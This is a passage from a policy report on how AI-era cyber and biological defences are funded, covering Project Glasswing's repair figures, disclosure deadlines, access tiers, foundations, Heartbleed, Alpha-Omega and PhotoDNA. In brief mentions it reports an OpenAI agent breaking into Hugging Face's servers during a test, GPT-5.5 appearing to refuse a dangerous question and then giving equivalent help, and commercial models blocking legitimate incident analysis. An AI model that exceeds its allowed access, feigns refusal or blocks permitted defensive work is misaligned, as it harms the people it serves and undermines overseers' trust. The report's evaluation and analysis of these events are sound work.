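| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Repairs rose more than sixfold while reports rose about threefold, but three times as many reported flaws were still waiting for a repair. The comparison is rough because Anthropic removed many duplicate reports from the November total. Many of the reports were also recent, and a maintainer who received one in late October had little time to act on it. The share of flaws repaired within 90 days of the report would be a better measure.

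According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the cause is that people can't check, report and repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other sources, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. That is quick for a single flaw, but a volunteer who receives twenty at once can't repair them all in that time.

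Companies repairing their own software moved much faster than open-source maintainers. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Maintainers of open-source projects repaired 532 of the flaws Anthropic reported between 22 May and 2 November, or about three a day. The companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model less capable than Mythos, so a better model cannot explain the difference. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

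The economics of externalities would predict this result, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of incentives. The companies also had paid engineers and the authority to change the code immediately, and they did not need coordinated disclosure. We also do not know how many flaws their scans found or how serious the repaired ones were.

Firefox helps to distinguish between these explanations because its code is open source, but Mozilla employs engineers to maintain it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser while testing Mythos. Open-source software can therefore be repaired quickly when someone pays for the work, and paying maintainers would probably reduce the backlog more than another round of scanning.

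Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before a flaw is published from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. According to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), the change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The old deadline was based on the assumption that a flaw could stay private for months because few people would find it independently, and AI has made that assumption less safe. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic will bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for some flaws that are hard to fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

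The reasoning about attackers is sound. If they are likely to find the same flaw soon, secrecy protects users for less time and a slow repair is more dangerous. A deadline also gives a software company a reason to hurry, but it doesn't give a volunteer more time, and publishing an unrepaired flaw can expose the users the programme is meant to protect. The shorter deadline will work much better if money or skilled help comes with the reports.

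### The dispute over the numbers

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is one of Glasswing's harshest critics. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity compares 217 repairs with 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. Anthropic counts 629 repairs as of the same date.

Both numbers come from Anthropic's records. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 629 are flaws for which a maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. VulnCheck counts only the 217 of these that are marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of hashes and outcomes. The other 412 are presumably still listed there as reported. The delay may be deliberate, since Anthropic normally waits for users to install a patch before it reveals the flaw.

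The larger number is the better measure of repairs, because a released patch protects the people who install it even if the ledger doesn't record it. The comparison with 37,966 candidates is also unfair to maintainers, who had never heard of most of them. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and repaired about one in eight. That is still a poor result for a programme meant to secure critical software, so the central complaint still holds.

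VulnCheck also points to duplicates, which rose from 2 in the ledger in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) does not support this reading, because it defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Flaws that somebody else had already discovered fall under other headings, such as withdrawn findings.

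Anthropic says that it had already reported many of the duplicates, so some maintainers must have received the same flaw more than once. The duplicates also provide a little evidence on whether separate AI searches tend to find the same flaws, which partly determines the value of a defender's head start. Claude models evidently do find some of the same flaws again, though models from different companies might overlap less.

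Garrity's criticism of the 94.2 per cent accuracy rate is stronger. Anthropic counts a flaw as valid even if someone already knew about it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The rate therefore shows that the model seldom reports a bug that does not exist, but not that each report is useful. The severity ratings are even less reliable. Of the 1,752 candidates that Mythos rated as serious and reviewers had checked by May, 90.6 per cent were real but only 62.4 per cent were serious.

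Unreviewed reports can be much worse. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that had been published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor ones and nine still needed assessment. Experts have examined curl closely for years, so new flaws may be unusually hard to find there. But the result shows why nobody should apply the 94.2 per cent to unreviewed reports. The volume of reports from all sources has since led the curl project to accept reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, which gives up some of the protection of private disclosure.

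Anthropic may be making this problem larger. In October, it offered free scans to open-source projects that ask for them (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers choose whether to join, but those who do must check the findings themselves, so this work passes from paid security firms to people who may be volunteers. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks each finding and sends a reproducible proof with it. He reports that maintainers have repaired 80 per cent of its 120 findings. He is describing his own project, and 120 findings are far easier to check than 38,000, but the result suggests that fewer and better reports get more flaws fixed. Anthropic could test this by publishing separate repair rates for reviewed and unreviewed reports.

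Another of VulnCheck's arguments is weaker. VulnCheck found 442 public records of flaws credited to Anthropic and evidence that attackers had used only two of them. Garrity concludes that the danger is less than Anthropic implied. But the low number could also mean that the programme is working well and maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers could use them.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme a fantastic public relations move. He objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data looked wrong, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. When he wrote in June, Anthropic had reported repairs to only 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed to maintainers.

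The ledger partly addresses Schneier's complaint about secrecy. Outsiders can use it to check the details of a flaw once the flaw becomes public, but not to check whether an unpublished finding is real or important. Schneier's post offers no comparison of its own on the model's quality. Anthropic cites the British government's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Mozilla also found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as it had in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. These results support the claim that Mythos was a large advance, but Mozilla compared it only with Anthropic's previous model.

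### What the partners' figures leave out

The counts of 217 and 629 exclude repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own products. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release. Companies often repair such flaws without announcing how they were found, so the programme may have led to many more repairs than the public count includes.

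Anthropic's largest count of flaws depends on this hidden work. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the company said in October that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That number comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Its open-source scans had found another 5,500 flaws by October, and over 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated serious.

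That estimate may be right if the partners that did not answer found about as many flaws as those that did, but partners with impressive results may have been more willing to reply. Outsiders cannot inspect the flaws or tell how strictly each partner verified them. Most importantly, the survey figure only counts flaws found, and the open-source record shows that repairs can lag far behind discoveries. Partners could publish how many flaws they had repaired and how long the repairs took without identifying the flaws, and we would learn much more about Glasswing from those figures than from a larger count of discoveries.

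### Cash, credits and permission

Company announcements often combine cash, credits and model access in one dollar figure. A maintainer can use cash to hire an engineer, but credits can be spent only on the donor's own product. Access is permission to use a model, sometimes at full price.

| Programme | Cash | Credits and other support | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | $4 million | Up to $100 million in credits | Selected partners; cash for open-source organisations |
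| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, August 2026 | None announced | $35 million in credits | Organisations helping to secure open-source software |
| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September 2026 | No separate sum given | $1 billion in subsidised access, training, support and partnerships | Defenders with limited resources |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, May 2026 | No sum given | Free model use and launch support | Vetted developers of biological defences |

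Anthropic's $4 million in cash went to open-source organisations, including Alpha-Omega, a project that funds security work. That is about 3 per cent of the $139 million the company has committed across Glasswing and the later fund, which is described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund's credits are at least meant for patching flaws and automating repairs. But maintainers lack time above all, and credits save them time only to the extent that the model can do their work.

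Credits also cost a company less to give than cash, because it values them at its selling price but bears only the cost of running the model. They can bring in customers as well. Once Glasswing's credits ran out, members would pay $25 for each million tokens (word fragments) they sent to Mythos and $125 for each million it produced. Credits can still help a utility that could not otherwise afford the model, but these differences mean that credits and cash should not be added together dollar for dollar.

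OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) offers $1 billion in subsidised use of the company's Daybreak security models, training, technical support and partnerships, with a target of using the full amount within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the billion as credit against OpenAI's own products. The company gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Applicants are not guaranteed funding or access.

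These are the under-resourced defenders that Glasswing's first round mostly missed. They may not be able to use so much help so quickly. If $1 billion were divided equally among the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that OpenAI had already approved for Daybreak, each would get $500,000. A small water utility with no security staff could not, on its own, make good use of that much AI in six months. The training may therefore matter more than the credits. OpenAI is testing the training with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a body that helps American public organisations with security. The pilot gives an initial group of water and public-sector defenders guided training and practical help in checking flaws and arranging repairs.

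OpenAI has also given access to more defenders than Glasswing did. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. In September, OpenAI promised to approve every verified government body for Blue at half price, while Red remained available on request at the standard price. More than 35 products and services from other companies also use the Daybreak models, so some defenders can benefit from them through an existing supplier. OpenAI's announcement gives the number of approved organisations and products but no total for repairs, so it doesn't yet show that broader access has made more systems safe.

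OpenAI had its own reasons to act. During a test in July, its AI agent had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that scrutiny increased afterwards and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Wanting to repair its reputation does not make OpenAI's help less useful, but it gives little assurance that the help will continue after the six months end.

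### The same approach in biology

Rosalind Biodefense applies this approach to a field with fewer paying customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* sets out the programme. The company gives vetted developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model it built for life sciences research, and helps them launch their tools. It invites work on early detection, screening, outbreak modelling and other public health defences.

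One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders by what a sequence might do, because comparing orders only with a list of known pathogens could miss a new design. It hopes GPT-Rosalind will help it analyse such sequences and write threat assessments. OpenAI has also given access to institutions outside the developer programme. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, is studying how the model could help choose and test medical treatments. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, has access to support its effort to develop a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat.

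Free access may be more valuable in biodefence than in ordinary software security, because a developer with few paying customers may otherwise be unable to afford a leading model. But model use is only one of the costs. A DNA supplier still has to adopt the finished screening tool, and a health authority has to act on an alarm. Rosalind Biodefense does not provide buyers for screening tools or alarm systems. Its launch announcement describes what participants hope to do, so there are no results yet to compare with Glasswing's repairs.

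### Warnings and refusals

Under Glasswing's original terms, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic said that partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing unrepaired flaws and becoming targets. But many organisations use the same software, so a bank that found a flaw in a shared component might have been unable to warn a smaller bank outside the programme.

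US Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". Quartz reports that Anthropic revised the terms in May. Partners may now share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers, industry groups and the public, provided they allow time for repairs and do not release details that would help attackers. This seems a clear improvement because it keeps only the useful restrictions. However, it took outside pressure to change terms that affected people who had no say in the contract.

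Defenders have also complained that safety controls block legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff had to give an AI system the attacker's commands and malicious files so it could reconstruct the attack. The commercial models they tried blocked the analysis. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, says that the staff turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run themselves. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

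Ondrejka argues that verified defenders should get full-strength tools, with a record of everything they do. He is chief technology officer of a company that sells AI software to the military, and he acknowledges that the company would benefit from better access. He also accepts the main objection, that an attacker needs the same capability and could steal a defender's account. Even so, strict controls slowed the victim's response in the Hugging Face case, while an attacker could have used an unrestricted model all along. Emergency access for verified victims would solve much of this problem without opening the model to everyone.

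### One programme with three levels of access

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which already gave approved security workers access to models with looser controls. The combined programme divides applicants into three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on approved users | Target for a decision |
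|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's security | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The Hacker News reports a test of these controls on Claude Opus 5.5. Users without approval could not get past the first prompt on any of the 50 tasks. The controls blocked 46 tasks under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without controls. The results do not show how often each tier refuses legitimate defensive work, which Anthropic admits still happens. Ondrejka suggests publishing refusal rates for approved work, which would be a fairer test of whether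 the controls are in the right place.

The new system is open to far more people than Glasswing was, and independent researchers can apply for the lowest tier. But existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, while Anthropic advises most infrastructure operators to apply for Defense Access, so the organisations Anthropic picked in the spring keep an advantage over many later applicants. Even the lowest tier requires a paid plan and security measures, and the requirements become stricter on 15 December. A small utility could find them hard to meet.

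Such a utility might do better to use a contractor or a finished product. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models on a customer's behalf, as long as their staff check the results and the customer never uses the model directly. It has also begun to build Mythos 5 into other companies' security tools, so that users receive suggested patches or alerts but cannot ask the model for an attack. This is a sensible way to reach defenders who have no time to learn a new system. However, Anthropic must approve each service separately, so it still decides which suppliers can offer one.

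The main argument for leaving these decisions to AI companies is speed. Anthropic had partners using Mythos before it announced the programme, and expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to 200 in two months. A public agency would have struggled to move that fast, or to understand an unreleased model as well as its developers did. Such a head start is very valuable when the adaptation buffer may last only months. Anthropic also relaxed its confidentiality terms and widened access when problems appeared.

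The drawback is that people outside the company depend on decisions they cannot contest. Anthropic sets the entry requirements, the price and the pace of reports to maintainers, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. The US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access, but most applicants deal with Anthropic alone. A rejected applicant, such as a hospital, may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application. In April, the company suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be best placed to run this work, but six months later it merged Glasswing into a programme of its own.

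## Defences paid for by foundations, start-ups and industry groups

Some protections, such as early warning of a new virus or the upkeep of widely used free software, have no obvious customer, and no single company has a strong reason to build them. Private money can still support this work through grants, investment in start-ups that hope to sell the protection, or funds that several firms pay into. These routes put different people in charge of choosing the work, and it is often unclear who will maintain the result once the first money runs out.

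### Grants for work without customers

The largest new donor is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) promised at least $1 billion over the following year for health, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", the Foundation's term for society's ability to cope with the risks of AI. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion over a longer period to AI resilience and curing diseases.

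Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it is finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The cybersecurity grants are meant mainly for organisations that cannot match large companies' spending on defence. In biology, the programme will favour defences that work against any pathogen, such as early detection, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. Zaremba names no recipients, and in autumn 2026 the OpenAI Foundation still showed his essay as the programme's latest news, so outsiders cannot tell how it has divided the money.

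SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, received $17.2 million for its detection team, according to its own *Building a three day early warning*. The team collects wastewater and nasal swabs and reads all the genetic material in them, a method called metagenomic sequencing. Most tests look for pathogens on a list and could miss an engineered one, but sequencing doesn't need a list. An AI system helps the team decide which unusual results deserve attention.

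SecureBio currently takes fourteen days to turn a sample into a result that someone can act on, and it plans to cut this to three. If infections double every three days, an alarm eleven days earlier would come when about one-thirteenth as many people had caught the disease. Most of the time saved will come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better use of rented computers, with little new research. The grant also pays for swabs in three more cities and for more sequencing. SecureBio's laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week, but it has run well below that because the materials are expensive.

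This is a good use of a grant, since the work has a clear target, a measurable result and no customer to pay for it. SecureBio will run the system, but the funded work lasts only a year, and a network large enough to protect a country would need far more money. SecureBio hopes to show governments and other donors what such a network would cost. Grants also funded its earlier work. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page lists $4 million in general support, less than a quarter of the new sum.

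Small grants buy much less. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*, OpenAI, the company, chose 14 organisations from more than 400 applicants for a separate $1 million programme. The grants average about $71,000, and each recipient can also receive up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. One recipient, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is studying how laboratories and AI developers in different countries could share warnings about biological risks. A grant of this size can fund a study of the legal barriers, but somebody else would have to pay to run the warning system.

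### How independent the OpenAI Foundation is

The OpenAI Foundation's money comes from OpenAI, whose products create some of the risks the Foundation wants to reduce. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported in January that the Foundation and the company shared all but one board member. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake in the company made up most of its estimated wealth of $130 billion. A rule that slowed OpenAI down could therefore reduce the Foundation's wealth even if it made the public safer.

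Taylor, the board's chair, regards this link as an advantage because the Foundation will have more to give if the company succeeds. The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate nonprofit that operates independently. In September 2026 it gave a board seat to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on AI standards for the US government. The Foundation says he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment adds some independence, but the Foundation's other directors can outvote him.

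California dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became commercial companies and their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards. Critics of OpenAI also point to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company but, they say, has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

Most large American foundations must distribute 5 per cent of their assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is legally a public charity. Five per cent of its $130 billion in assets would be $6.5 billion, while the planned $1 billion is less than 0.8 per cent. The Foundation would have to sell shares to give much more. Selling some would also protect its programmes against a fall in the value of AI companies, which is one reason a coalition of more than 60 organisations wants it to diversify.

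The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* concludes from the 26 per cent stake that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That confuses ownership with control, since the Foundation kept formal authority over the company. But most of the Foundation's directors also direct the company, which makes it difficult for them to use that authority against it.

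The grants give some reassurance. SecureBio's grant pays only for detecting pathogens and does not limit what it may publish. SecureBio also tests AI models for biological risks, and the Foundation's money could have made it reluctant to criticise OpenAI, but the team that tests models has its own leadership and budget. While the grant was still under discussion, that team published its finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave equivalent help. PICO California, a member of the critics' coalition, also received $450,000 from the Foundation without special limits on its advocacy. However, OpenAI had sent subpoenas to several nonprofit critics during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, which some of them saw as intimidation.

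How much the conflict matters depends on what the grant is for. OpenAI has no reason to want pathogen detection to be slow, so the Foundation is a reasonable funder for it. The Foundation is a much less suitable main funder for outside tests of OpenAI's models or for campaigns to regulate them, because good work there could cost the company money. Recipients might soften their criticism without being asked. The company might also cite the grants as a reason to spend less on its own safeguards, although a single detection project covers only one of the ways AI could contribute to a biological disaster.

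### Finding projects and people to run them

A foundation with a billion dollars to spend can still run short of good projects to fund. In its advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the OpenAI Foundation seeks someone to identify organisations that ought to exist and find people to build them. IFP, the think tank whose case for public funding appeared earlier, has set up a programme to do this.

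IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) began as a collection of essays, each proposing an ambitious AI project in science or security. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to submit a proposal. If a proposal is successful, IFP works with its author to turn it into a plan, publishes the plan, introduces the author to philanthropic funders and helps recruit a leader. The author receives $10,000. IFP also pays $1,000 for a successful referral or a new idea that it publishes, and it keeps a database of people who would like to found or join a project but have no project idea of their own.

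The security proposals include a network for detecting pathogens and *The Great Refactor*, a plan to use AI to remove a common class of memory errors from important open-source code. IFP's editors choose which ideas to develop, and funders decide which ones get built. This should help with neglected work, because a donor can judge a budgeted plan with a named leader much more easily than a general worry about software. But it leaves open who will pay for upkeep, and some plans also need a government, such as the one for a test programme led by the US Department of Defense to find hidden malicious behaviour in AI models. IFP could show how well the method works by reporting how many plans have gained a leader and funding, and how many of those projects are still running two years later.

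### Investment in defensive start-ups

Investors expect a return, so a start-up needs a protection it can sell. In late 2025, OpenAI led the first large investment in Red Queen Bio, a $15 million seed round. Channel Africa reports that the start-up wants defences against biological weapons to improve at least as fast as attackers' use of AI. A month earlier, OpenAI had backed Valthos, which makes biosecurity software. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company would consider more such investments.

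A start-up's founders choose the product, but it has to be one that investors will back. The company maintains it for as long as customers pay. For a tool that needs constant updating, this can work better than a grant, because the income continues after the first version is finished.

Investors need a return, which rules out a good deal of useful work. Suppose $15 million buys a fifth of a company, and only one company in five succeeds while the others become worthless. For the investor to break even on average, the successful company must be worth $375 million, even if it never issues more shares. A company that sells DNA screening to hundreds of suppliers might reach that value, but one that builds a public virus alarm probably would not unless a government agreed to buy the alarm.

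An AI company that invests in a protective AI start-up has the same conflict of interest as a developer that sells protection against its own models. Other investors, and customers who test the product independently, would reduce the risk that the start-up chooses what to build to suit OpenAI.

### Heartbleed and the Core Infrastructure Initiative

Companies can also share the cost of something they all use. The best-known attempt began after researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, in April 2014. OpenSSL is free software that encrypts the connection between a website and its visitors.

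To check that the connection was still open, a visitor's computer could send the website a short message, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a single character, claim that it was about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the secret key that protected the whole site. The mistake had been in released versions for two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company, Codenomicon, independently found it. Netcraft, which surveys the internet, estimated that around half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

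OpenSSL had one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Some of the world's richest companies depended on the software, but each could use it without paying and leave the upkeep to others.

Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation had persuaded 13 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, to join the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Each promised $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million altogether. These terms dealt with free riding quite well because the payment was trivial for companies of that size, every member paid at least the same minimum, and the public list of members showed who had not joined.

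The paying companies chose the projects with advice from a board of outside experts. The first money paid for two full-time developers and a security audit for OpenSSL. It also went to two other neglected programs, one for logging in to remote computers and one for keeping computers' clocks accurate. The projects' maintainers kept control of the code. The Initiative later ranked other open-source projects by risk and gave a badge to those that followed good security practice.

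### Alpha-Omega and the return of the money

The Initiative outlasted its three-year pledges, and in 2020 the Linux Foundation moved its work into a broader body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In December 2021 another severe flaw came to light in free software that companies everywhere relied on: Log4j, a volunteer-maintained tool that records what a program does. After seven years of shared funding, the funders had repaired OpenSSL's finances but had not found every other project in the same position.

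Two months later, Google and Microsoft put $5 million into Alpha-Omega. Through "Alpha", it worked directly with the maintainers of the most important projects, and through "Omega", it planned to scan at least 10,000 others automatically. Alpha-Omega says in *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* that it would like open-source security to become normal, even "boring".

The next large payment, in March 2026, also followed an emergency. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, to be managed by Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. The seven donors belong to five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. AWS attributes the funding to a surge in AI-generated reports of flaws, and notes that one Anthropic model had recently found more than 500 serious flaws. Some donors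 were therefore choosing how much to pay towards a problem that their own products had made worse.

The $12.5 million donation is useful but small. If a skilled engineer costs $200,000 a year, it would pay for about 62 engineers for one year. Anthropic alone has since reported flaws to 680 projects, and the backlog under Project Glasswing grew after the donation.

This history suggests that a common fund can outlast the crisis that prompted it, but that large new payments tend to come only after another crisis. The organisations and some of their staff have been in place for twelve years, which allowed companies to give money quickly in 2022 and 2026. Because maintainers also need salaries between crises, a rolling pledge, in which companies always commit funds three years ahead, would suit the work better than a new appeal after each emergency.

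Industry groups can pool money for research in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, oversees an AI Safety Fund that chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The projects include tests of how much AI helps people with cyber operations, and further work by SecureBio on dangerous tasks that AI agents might perform. A recipient with several donors has less reason to fear offending any one of them. But the donors still share an interest in avoiding strict regulation, so money from outside the industry remains important for this kind of testing.

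### PhotoDNA, a tool given away

In 2009, Microsoft took a simpler approach and gave away a finished tool, PhotoDNA. It had built the tool with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, to find copies of known images of child sexual abuse. Investigators kept finding the same pictures, but an ordinary hash changes with every edit, so it could not match a copy that had been resized or saved in another format.

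PhotoDNA turns a picture black and white, shrinks it to a standard size, divides it into squares and records how the brightness changes within each square. The result is a list of numbers that stays almost the same after small edits to the picture. A website computes this list for each picture users upload and compares it with the lists for known abuse images. If two lists are close enough, the site can block the picture and report it.

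Microsoft donated PhotoDNA, a tool for detecting known images of child sexual abuse, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit. Facebook adopted it in 2011, followed by others including Twitter, Reddit and Discord. In 2015 Microsoft added a free online version for companies that could not easily run the software themselves. American law requires companies to report such images if they find them, but not to search for them. Adoption was therefore largely voluntary, but it cost little and protected a company's reputation. NCMEC received more than 36 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2023, though many concerned repeated images and some came from other detection tools.

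Microsoft chose what PhotoDNA would target and maintains the tool, while NCMEC and similar organisations maintain the lists of known images. NCMEC gets much of its money from the US government, so this privately donated tool depends partly on public money to keep its lists up to date.

Its main limit is that it recognises only pictures that somebody has already found and listed. AI image generators make this limit more serious because they can produce endless new pictures. NCMEC received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The tool also misses a listed picture that has been edited enough, and a company cannot scan pictures on its servers if users encrypt them end to end, so that only the sender and receiver can see them.

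### How the two cases do on the four-part test

| Test | Shared funding for open-source software | PhotoDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Was the target clear? | Partly. Funders could name weak projects, but not the next one to fail | Yes. It had to find copies of known images |
| Could success be measured? | Partly. Funders could count audits and repairs, but not the attacks they prevented | Yes for known images, no for new ones |
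| Was there a buyer? | No. Sponsors paid because users did not | None was needed, because Microsoft gave the tool away and websites had reasons to use it |
| Did an adversary adapt? | Yes. Attackers looked for neglected projects | Yes. Offenders could alter images or use encrypted services |

The attack on XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files, is the clearest example of an attacker exploiting neglect. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the program's overworked maintainer and gained the authority to release new versions. In early 2024, they used that authority to insert a hidden way into other people's computers. A Microsoft engineer discovered it by chance after noticing that logging in took half a second longer than usual. A fund that pays only for finding accidental mistakes would probably have missed this attack, but a second trusted and paid maintainer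 might have prevented it.

PhotoDNA resembles DNA-order screening quite closely, since both depend on a list of known dangers and on wide adoption. PhotoDNA's record is encouraging evidence that companies will use a free and reliable screening tool without a legal duty to do so. It is weaker evidence that they will use defences that rely on the largest AI models. Checking one more picture costs almost nothing, but searching a large program for flaws can be expensive every time, so users would still have to pay to run such a tool even if a company gave it away.

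### Charging for repairs

Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, charges some users of free software for repairing it through a project called Lightwell. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reports that IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 of their engineers to the project, which they launched in June. The $5 billion is 400 times what the AI and cloud companies gave to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in March. Early customers include Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Mastercard and Visa.

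Banks often run old versions of free programs because an upgrade might break something else. A maintainer usually repairs the current version, which doesn't help a bank that cannot install it. Under Lightwell's premium service, the bank reports a flaw in the exact version it uses. Red Hat judges how serious the flaw is, writes a repair for that version, and checks with the program's maintainers that the change is acceptable. It then builds the corrected program on its own machines and signs it digitally, so the bank can confirm where it came from before installing it.

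Red Hat can charge for this because a bank that doesn't subscribe won't receive the tested patch for its old version. That avoids much of the free-riding problem and gives Red Hat a reason to keep the service going between crises. The service also spares maintainers some work, since Red Hat's engineers check the reports and write the patches.

By early October, Lightwell had repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java software, or three to four a day. Open-source maintainers were repairing the flaws Anthropic reported at about the same rate, with far less money. The comparison is rough because the two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, and much of Lightwell's $5 billion is presumably for future work. Even so, Lightwell has not yet shown that a very large budget makes repairs much faster.

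Customers choose which flaws get priority, so the service will favour the programs that banks use. Other users benefit when maintainers add Red Hat's repair to the free version. A hospital running an old version that no subscriber uses would get nothing from the premium service and would probably lack the staff to make the repair itself.

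## Government and industry building AI defences together

Governments have a reason to fund repairs that no customer will pay for, but they employ few people who could build the tools. The usual argument for public-private partnerships is that they combine the government's public purpose with the skills of private companies. Four recent projects have tried this in different ways.

| Form | Case | What government contributes | What companies contribute | Who decides |
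|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize competition | AI Cyber Challenge, US, 2023–2025 | Prizes, rules and a test | AI models, advice and some of the teams | Government sets the task, teams choose the method |
| Directed research | UPGRADE, US, from 2024 | More than $50 million | Research and engineering under contract | Government sets the research areas and picks the teams |
| Shared coordination | Gold Eagle, US, from July 2026 | Staff and a reporting system | Reports of flaws, if they choose | Government ranks the flaws, software owners decide on repairs |
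| Joint laboratory | AI Biosecurity Lab, UK, announced October 2026 | £100 million | Up to £200 million in credits and model access | An independent non-profit |

### A prize for repairing software

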